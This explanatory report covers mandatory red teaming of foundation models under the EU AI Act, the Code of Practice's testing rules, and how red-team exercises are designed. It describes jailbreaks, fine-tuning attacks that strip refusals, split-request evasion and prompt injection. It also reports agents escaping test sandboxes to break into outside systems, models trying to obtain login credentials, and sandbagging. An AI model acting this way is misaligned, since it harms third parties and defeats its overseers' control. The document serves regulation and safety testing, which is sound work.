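# Mandatory red teaming of foundation models under the EU AI Act: which models, what tests, and who performs them

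## Foundation models, red teaming and the two levels of duty in the AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One part covers the models underlying chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. It requires the companies behind the most capable of these models to attack them in tests, to look for ways they could do serious harm, and to document the work. This kind of testing is usually called red teaming. Companies with less capable models have no such duty, and scholars, campaigners and industry disagree about whether they should.

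### Foundation models and how EU law measures them

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021, choosing "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and others build on it. A developer trains the model once, at great expense, typically by having it predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. It can then summarise contracts, write software or answer medical questions, often from an instruction alone and sometimes after a little further training. Thousands of products may run on one model, so a flaw in the model can appear in all of them.

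The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for nearly the same thing as a foundation model. Under Article 3(63), such a model shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many downstream systems. The Act distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is what people use. According to the European Commission's published answers to questions about the Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds components such as a user interface. The provider of a model is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A downstream provider builds a system or product on a model, usually someone else's. Lawmakers could impose a testing duty on either provider, and which one should bear it is part of the dispute.

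Nobody has a ruler for generality, so EU law leans on a quantity that developers can count. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total used in training measures how much computation went into a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include two ways of estimating it. For a standard large language model the approximation is

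C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore comes to about 10^25 FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. On Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed, 10^23 FLOP takes about 56,000 chip-hours, and 10^25 FLOP about 5.6 million.

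### What red teaming is

Red teaming is a structured attempt to make a model fail or cause harm, by people or programs acting as adversaries. The term comes from American war games of the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side and tried to beat their colleagues on the blue team. The reasoning was that people are bad at finding flaws in their own plans. Computer security adopted the term and the idea. A company hires a team to break into its network by any route a real intruder might take, including tricking an employee over the phone, and then fixes the weaknesses the team exploited.

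AI developers began red teaming large language models around 2022. Whereas a network intruder looks for a way in, someone testing a chatbot already has access through the text box and looks for words that bring out something the developer meant to prevent. A tester who is refused instructions for making a toxin might ask for them again as a scene in a novel, in another language, or through ten harmless-looking questions whose answers can be combined. Some testers retrain the model slightly to see whether its safeguards (the measures that stop it from giving harmful help) still work. Others give it tools and see whether it can break into a computer.

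People often conflate red teaming with benchmarks and audits. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks and scoring rule, so the scores are comparable. A red team adapts its attacks to the model's responses and looks for the model's worst behavior, whereas a benchmark usually reports an average. This makes red teaming results hard to compare between models, and a red team that finds nothing has shown only that this particular team found nothing in the time it had. In practice the two methods overlap, because developers save attacks that worked and run them against the next model as a benchmark.

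An auditor checks a company or product against a standard written in advance. This can include checking whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether its records match what it did. An auditor can do this without attacking the model, though they may well review a red-team report.

The Act's operative term is "adversarial testing", which is broader than red teaming and refers to tests that attack a model. Annex XI, which lists what providers must document, gives red teaming as an example.

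### The two levels

Article 53 is the lower level. It applies to providers of all general-purpose AI models, who must:

- keep a current technical file on how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found, and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them;
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand what the model can and cannot do;
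- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers at this level must document the results of their evaluation, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or require them to red team the model.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and this evaluation includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The provider's own staff or independent outsiders may do the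 testing (European Commission, *Recital 114*).

The level of duty therefore depends on what counts as systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission concludes from these two definitions that a provider who shows that a model lacks high-impact capabilities has also shown that it poses no systemic risk. Helping people do considerable damage would therefore not be enough to make a mid-sized model a systemic-risk model.

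Article 51 sets out two ways a model can enter the upper level. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the cumulative computation used in training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model reaches that figure, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can contest the presumption, for instance with benchmark results showing that it is well behind the leading models, but carries the burden of proof and must meet the upper level's duties in the meantime. Strong safeguards are not grounds for contesting the presumption, because the Commission considers that they manage the risk without removing it.

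The second route is designation, by which the European Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, its autonomy and access to tools, and its number of users. Without such a decision, the Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or to comply with the safety and security duties. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology changes, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

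Open-source models get a partial exemption, which does not waive any duty to test for safety. It frees providers from having to prepare technical documentation, give information to downstream providers and appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because a model's parameters reveal little about the data behind them. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, publish its parameters along with information on its architecture and usage, and charge nothing for access. The European Commission treats a licence as disqualifying if it limits use to research or requires separate permission above a certain number of monthly users. An open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, therefore does not automatically qualify.

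The exemption makes no difference to red teaming, because models at the lower level have no adversarial testing duty and models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

### Which models "every model" would take in

A rule for every foundation model must define which models it covers, and the obvious candidate is the Act's own category of general-purpose models. The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an indicative criterion. Under it, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, so the final version covers fewer models. The Commission says it raised the threshold because the draft's examples below 10^23 were research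 models from universities and non-profits, which were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is low by current standards, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission associates it with models of about one billion parameters, though its own examples show that size and training computation are only loosely related. A language model with 600 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone, exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The models in dispute are those between the two thresholds.

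The compute threshold does not settle a model's classification by itself. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or sharpens images does not count as general-purpose, however much computation went into training it. A model below the threshold can count if it is unusually versatile. Models that serve only scientific research fall outside the Act altogether. The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The proxy is even weaker for distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of a large one, because the computation used to train the large model is left out of the small model's total. A distilled model can therefore be considerably more capable than its FLOP figure suggests.

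The European Commission treats everything that one provider develops from the same large initial training run as a single model, whatever the versions are called, so "every model" covers fewer things than a list of product launches would suggest. The provider's duties apply throughout that model's life. A testing rule built on the Act's categories would therefore continue to apply to the model as it changes, rather than start again with each release.

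Many firms modify models that someone else built. If each of them became a provider, a duty on all providers would apply to many small companies, but the guidelines mostly prevent this. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that means more than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

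Few modifications come close to this threshold today, as the European Commission acknowledges. The consequences of meeting it differ between the two levels. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. For a model with systemic risk, the modified version also counts as having systemic risk, and its new provider takes on the Article 55 duties, including adversarial testing. The one-third figure is indicative, so a modification that used less compute but stripped out a powerful model's safeguards might still meet the underlying test of a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines do not settle that case, and they do not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

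These figures have not changed so far. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dated 30 July, still gives 10^23 as the current criterion. The EU did amend the Act that month, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to December 2027 and August 2028. None of its 47 recitals, which set out the reasons for the amendments, gives a reason for changing the systemic-risk threshold or the testing duty. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve, by implementing act, the Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 that providers can follow to show they comply. Such approval would have given the code general validity across the EU.

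### How the line came to be drawn

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, classified AI systems by use. It treated a system for screening job applicants as high-risk, but not a spam filter. This scheme did not fit models that could do either job well, and the gap was hard to ignore after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Act in June 2023. Article 28b of that position would have applied to every foundation model, including open-source ones. Before release, the provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law through design, testing and analysis, for example by involving independent experts. The article did not mention red teaming, but it put a general duty to test on all providers, which the final Act does not.

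Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of member states in the second half of 2023, proposed in October and November to sort foundation models into tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful. Red teams entered the text at this point. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), by the law firm Akin, summarises the version of 7 November, under which "high-impact" foundation models would face adversarial evaluations by internal or qualified external red teams. According to this summary, the Commission would have to use these evaluations in its supervision, whereas the final Act makes providers responsible for the testing. Later in November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models of any size and proposed codes of conduct instead.

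On the night of 8 December 2023, negotiators agreed to keep binding rules for all general-purpose models, as Parliament wanted, but to require adversarial testing only for an upper tier, which was close to the Spanish design. The 10^25 FLOP presumption marked the boundary between the tiers. The threshold was so a compromise between Parliament, which wanted every foundation model tested, and governments, some of which wanted no statutory duty. It was not a measured point at which models become dangerous.

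The duties for both levels have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and some releases still benefit from this delay because later versions from the same training run count as the same model. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has begun by requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it asked in November for details of recent safety incidents and of what the companies changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

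Some scholars, including the lawyer Philipp Hacker, and some campaigners want red teaming to be mandatory for every foundation model. Others would limit the requirement to the few most capable models, or apply it instead to the products that companies build on foundation models. They disagree about whether smaller models pose the relevant risks, how well red teaming works, what it costs, and who should do it.

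## What the Act already requires for the most capable models

Article 55(1)(a) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The duty takes up one sentence, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces in full. Almost all the practical detail comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice. Proposals to red-team every foundation model would extend this duty to models without systemic risk.

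### The wording of Article 55(1)(a)

Article 55 requires "standardised protocols and tools" but names none. Article 55(2) leaves the details to European harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such a standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

The protocols and tools must also reflect the state of the art. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever the providers of such models accept among themselves as the best available method. A provider therefore can't defend a weak test by saying that its competitors run it too. It may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the systemic risk. The requirements that protocols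 be standardised and state of the art conflict somewhat, because standards take years to agree and attacks on language models change much faster.

Providers must both conduct and document adversarial testing. Recital 114 adds that they should do the necessary evaluations, particularly before the model first goes on the market. Annex XI requires the technical file to describe the provider's evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and metrics. Where applicable, the file must also describe how the provider carried out internal or external adversarial testing. Signatories of the code keep their documentation for at least ten years after release. Neither the article nor the annex specifies how many attacks a provider must try, how long the testers must spend or what result counts as a pass.

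The closing words limit the duty to systemic risks, so testing whether a customer-service chatbot insults people does not count towards it. Because the purpose includes mitigation, providers must also act to address any serious weakness they find.

### One model's path through the Code of Practice

Suppose a company is training a language model that can write and run software, and expects the training to use more than 10^25 FLOP. It notifies the Commission. If it has signed the chapter, it must confirm a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out how the company will assess risks and decide which are acceptable.

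During training, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that it has chosen and justified in the framework. A trigger point might be a certain amount of training compute, a date, or the model's first access to a new tool. These tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for the full evaluation. If they reveal something worrying, the company has to investigate further and may have to begin the full assessment early.

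The full assessment must take place at least once before the model goes on the market. It starts with a list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company keeps those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Whatever that exercise yields, it must also assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident worse.
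- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives them or replicates itself.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

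The chapter also includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and non-consensual intimate images as examples for the company to draw on when compiling the longer list. The company must consider these risks, but must evaluate the model for them only if it concludes that they are systemic.

The company then writes scenarios for each risk. One for cyber offence might describe a criminal gang using the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write code to exploit it. The chapter lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are "appropriate". The scenarios it chooses determine which attackers the testers will have to match.

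The company gathers background information from sources such as incident databases, published research and expert interviews, and then evaluates the model under Measure 3.2. That measure lists red teaming as one example method, along with question-and-answer sets, benchmarks and simulations. It also lists human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait so that they can study it. A signatory could rely mostly on these other methods for a particular risk. It could not drop adversarial testing altogether, because the Act itself requires it and Appendix 3.3, later in the chapter, requires tests of the safeguards under attack. Measure 3.2 also requires some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

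The company uses the results to work out how the harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity. It can express the estimate as a range of percentages and euros or as a word such as "moderate".

Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. For each of the four specified risks, it must define tiers of measurable capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin in case the tests missed some of what the model can do, the model improves later, or attackers get round the safeguards. The company may go ahead if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The chapter sets no maximum share of successful attacks and no common tiers, so two companies could get the same red-team result and reach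 opposite decisions, provided each had justified its criteria.

The company normally gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and to describe the tasks, the scoring and the testers' efforts to bring out the model's abilities. The company must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any individual runs that contribute materially to understanding a risk.

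An official can see from five samples what a test looked like, but will seldom find a rare failure in them. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of runs, the chance that five random samples include one is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more. In an open letter of November 2026, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results itself.

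### How good the tests must be

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the quality standard for the full evaluation. A test needs internal validity, meaning its results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. Samwald and colleagues suggest showing this through steps such as using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, and repeating the test with stronger or weaker prompts. A test also needs external validity, meaning its results are a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

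The results must also be reproducible, meaning that someone with the same data, code and conditions should get consistent results. This is harder to meet when people do the red teaming. A provider can save and rerun the prompts that worked, but a second team starting from scratch may find different weaknesses, or none. The chapter does not resolve this, though it allows several kinds of evidence, including peer review and giving the AI Office the evaluation code and data.

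Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. The techniques it lists include fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing time per answer. Testers must at least match what the misusers in the risk scenario could manage. If the gang in the hospital scenario would connect the model to hacking tools and let it try thousands of times, a tester who only types requests into a chat window has not met the standard. Testers must also match how customers are likely to use the model, including the software and tools around it. They must minimise the risk that the model misleads them, for instance by sandbagging (performing below its ability when it detects a test).

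The more a provider relies on its safeguards, the harder it must attack them in testing. If a provider considers its model safe because the model is bad at biology, it mainly needs to demonstrate that weakness. If the model is good at biology and the provider's case for release is that the model refuses dangerous requests, the provider has to test those refusals in depth. The appendix gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of adversarial pressure. Jailbreaking uses prompts to get past the safeguards, while fine-tuning attacks retrain the model to remove them.

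The testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. Examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed a widely used evaluation method, and three years of work in the field. The company must give them enough computing power and engineering support, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a shorter evaluation is not automatically a breach. In most cases the company must also bring in qualified, independent external evaluators.

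### Relief for models that resemble a tested one

A company that releases a cheaper version of last year's model can avoid some of this work by showing that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well, as it is presumed to if it developed that model itself, and must have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

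The new model then has to meet three conditions: the company foresees no materially different risk scenario; the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences; and the company knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. If the model meets these conditions for a given risk, the company need not bring in outside evaluators for that risk. If it meets them for every identified risk, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly updates that the chapter otherwise requires for a provider's most capable models. The company still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks. If the reference model later stops qualifying as one, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

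The relief avoids repetition but can miss weakened safeguards. Benchmark scores show whether a model has become more capable, but give little indication of whether its safeguards have become easier to break. The company must take known differences in safeguards into account, though it may not know of any until someone has attacked the new model.

### Signatories, non-signatories and enforcement

As of September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models have systemic risk, so it currently has no practical effect on many of the smaller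 signatories.

Providers that refuse to sign the code still have the duty. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not describe those means, so the provider must make its own case that its red teaming is good enough. Signatories get a route that the Commission has already accepted as adequate, with less paperwork and more certainty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", which slightly overstates it, because Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for harmonised standards and the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

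The Commission can fine a provider both for breaching the duty and for refusing an information request, as Stan notes. For a company that fails its risk assessment, though, losing access to the EU market could cost more than the fine. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

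The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another,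 and it may fine the company if it ignores that one too.

By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests, after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In OpenAI's case, an agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope. If they are right, the Commission can require proof that a provider tested its model before release, but may have little power over harm the model does during those tests.

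The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 does not appear to have changed the testing duty. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Omnibus did ban AI systems that generate non-consensual explicit content or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. Signatories can still rely on the code, but the Commission no longer has the power to give it general validity and so cannot extend it to non-signatories such as Meta.

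### Legal routes to a wider duty

The Commission can extend the duty to more models without new legislation, either by lowering the compute threshold or by designating individual models. Amending Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models, would require Parliament and the Council to pass new legislation.

The Commission can lower the threshold by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It could formally lower the figure from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, which would cover nearly every general-purpose model. But the figure only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the provider of a one-billion-parameter model could rebut with a few benchmark scores. The EU treaties also allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, so a threshold low enough to make the definition of systemic risk meaningless could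 be challenged in court.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter want it to apply only to providers of the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and they want the Commission to update the threshold, make the presumption easier to contest quickly, and consider criteria based on capability.

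The European Commission must justify each designation separately, so it can use designation to bring in an individual dangerous model below the threshold, but not a whole class of models. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a fairly small model that acts well on its own could qualify. The Commission's scientific panel, whose 60 members took up their posts in June 2026, can prompt a decision by issuing a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

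Extending mandatory testing to every general-purpose model would require amending the Act, since the code of practice is voluntary and its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Lawmakers could add a testing duty to Article 53 without changing the systemic-risk threshold. They could not simply copy Article 55(1)(a), because it requires testing for systemic risks. By the Act's definition, those risks come only from high-impact capabilities, which most of the newly covered models would lack. An amendment would have to specify which harms providers of ordinary models should test for and whether the duty applies to free open-source models.

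## How a red-team exercise is designed and scored

Neither the Act nor the Code of Practice prescribes a design, but most red-team exercises follow similar stages. The organisers specify the harm to test for and the adversary to simulate, choose which version of the model to attack and with what access, recruit domain experts and attackers, and agree a budget and a rule for stopping. The team then attacks the model, grades its answers and reports the results. The developer fixes what it can, and the team tests again.

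A hypothetical company wants to publish Tarn, an open-weight language model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Training took roughly 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation, a little under a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold, so the Act does not require the company to red-team Tarn. The company decides to do so anyway for one harm, fraud by criminals who pretend to be the victim's bank.

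### Naming the harm and the adversary

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out the scheme they use to describe an attack. For Tarn it might look like this:

| Part of the scheme | Meaning | Tarn |
|---|---|---|
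| System | The model or product under test | The model as anyone could download it |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | Two fraudsters with little technical skill, €1,000 and two weeks |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps needed to repeat it | Obtain the model, get past its refusals, produce messages and call scripts |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Unknown before the test |
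| Impact | The harm that follows | A bank customer transfers savings to the fraudsters |

Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise planners to start there and work backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. A team that starts from a favourite attack technique may well break the model in a way that would hurt nobody. The model's abilities and its setting also narrow the search. If a model can't read encoded text, for instance, there is no point in testing it with encoded requests. The setting matters because the same model can do far more damage summarising patient records than helping someone write a novel.

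The person a tester plays need not be malicious. Microsoft's testers have also posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it.

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compare AI red teaming with the older practice in computer security and find AI red teaming weak at this planning stage. They cite a review of 99 papers about AI red teams, none of which reported any preparatory stage before the attack. They also repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores whether the attacker could get the same material from a web search. This criticism applies to Tarn because fraudsters already have old scam templates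 and other free models, so the company also needs to know what Tarn would add.

### Content, capability and conduct

What counts as a failure depends on the harm. With harmful or illegal content, such as a fraud script, the model fails if it produces the content. Testers ask for it in many different ways and grade the responses. They should also send harmless requests on the same subjects, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

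When testing for a dangerous capability, such as designing a weapon or breaking into computers, testers want to know whether the model can do the task. A refusal can hide an ability that an attacker would later unlock, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. They score each task as completed or not, for example by checking whether the model's code took over the target machine.

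Tests of a model's own conduct check whether it misbehaves without being asked to. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, might lie about having finished a job or go beyond its permissions. Testers give it an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, leave it an opportunity to misbehave, and read the log of what it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes one such test, in which testers set computer tasks behind a login screen and supplied no login details. Every Claude model then in production tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every run, which requests for harmful text would not have revealed.

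Agents also face prompt injection attacks, in which a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read while working for the user. The user may be innocent and the request harmless.

Good results on one target are weak evidence of good results on others. xAI (2026) reported that Grok 4.20 complied with almost no harmful requests in chat, and with only 1–2% when users added a jailbreak. But it complied with 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs for agents, and prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time on another benchmark, AgentDojo. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows a similar split for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model's results for harmful requests in chat were close to its predecessor's, but as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

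Agent tests can do real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing the records of its own cybersecurity tests, which it did in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A team that tests hacking ability therefore needs a sealed environment and should tell the model plainly which machines it may attack. Tarn will only write text, so the company can skip these precautions.

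### Choosing the version, the team and the budget

Testers can attack the finished product, with its filters and monitoring, or the bare model. Testing the finished product shows what a customer could get it to do today. But people who download an open-weight model can leave the filters off and retrain it. The company therefore tests both the version of Tarn it plans to publish, which has learned to refuse requests for help with fraud, and a copy that an engineer has fine-tuned to stop refusing. The fine-tuning costs €200 in rented computing, well within the fraudsters' budget.

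Much of the preparation for a capability test goes into elicitation, or getting the model to show what it can do, and small changes in the set-up can change the score. The ExploitBench benchmark uses 41 security flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and has 16 markers of progress towards a working attack. When Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 to stop at any point, the model reached an average of 11.80 markers. When it was automatically prompted to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61.

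Developers vary widely in how much elicitation they report. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight of them had published about their 2025 models. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50. Anthropic used helpful-only versions of its models and rewrote its prompts after studying failures. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no elicitation, which may mean they did little or only that they published little.

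A red team needs people who can get answers out of a model and people who can judge those answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can judge whether a text contains hate speech but cannot reliably judge whether advice on medicine, hacking or weapons is sound, so Microsoft brought in specialists. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models, refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but the team would not assume the same of languages with less training data. Microsoft also lets testers step away from disturbing material and supports their mental health.

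For Tarn, the company hires two former bank fraud investigators and two experienced attackers, and adds one of its own engineers. The team has 15 working days, or 75 person-days.

Before starting, the company and the red team agree on rules of engagement, a term from computer security, which set the scope, the limits, and who may publish what and when. Sinha and colleagues want the host organisation to promise legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and to allow publication after a grace period. In return, testers would keep to the adversary they agreed to simulate and disclose their findings responsibly. Sinha and colleagues point out that the terms of use of the leading AI providers often give researchers no such protection.

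The team also decides in advance how much testing to do: 300 direct requests, five days of open-ended probing, and 2,000 automated attacks. If it stopped at the first success, it would know that Tarn can fail, but not how often or in how many ways. Continuing until Tarn produced a reassuring run of refusals would make the reported rate of successful attacks too low. The probing continues even if an attack succeeds on the first morning, because the company wants a list of weaknesses.

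### What people, programs and trials can each find

Human testers are best at finding problems that nobody has put on a list. They can follow up an odd answer, notice that a reply would frighten a vulnerable person, or combine several small weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic handwritten attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. In one operation, testers found that a model usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when they arrived as images. In another, they connected a leading language model to speech software and built a working prototype of an automated telephone scammer.

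Red teams also test the software around the model. One video-processing product had a serious security flaw because it relied on ordinary software that was out of date, and a team that only prompted the model would have missed it.

But human testers are slow and expensive. In their five days, Tarn's testers find three weaknesses. The model refuses less often in Portuguese than in English, it gives in during long conversations, and it will help with a fraud when the request is split into innocent-looking parts.

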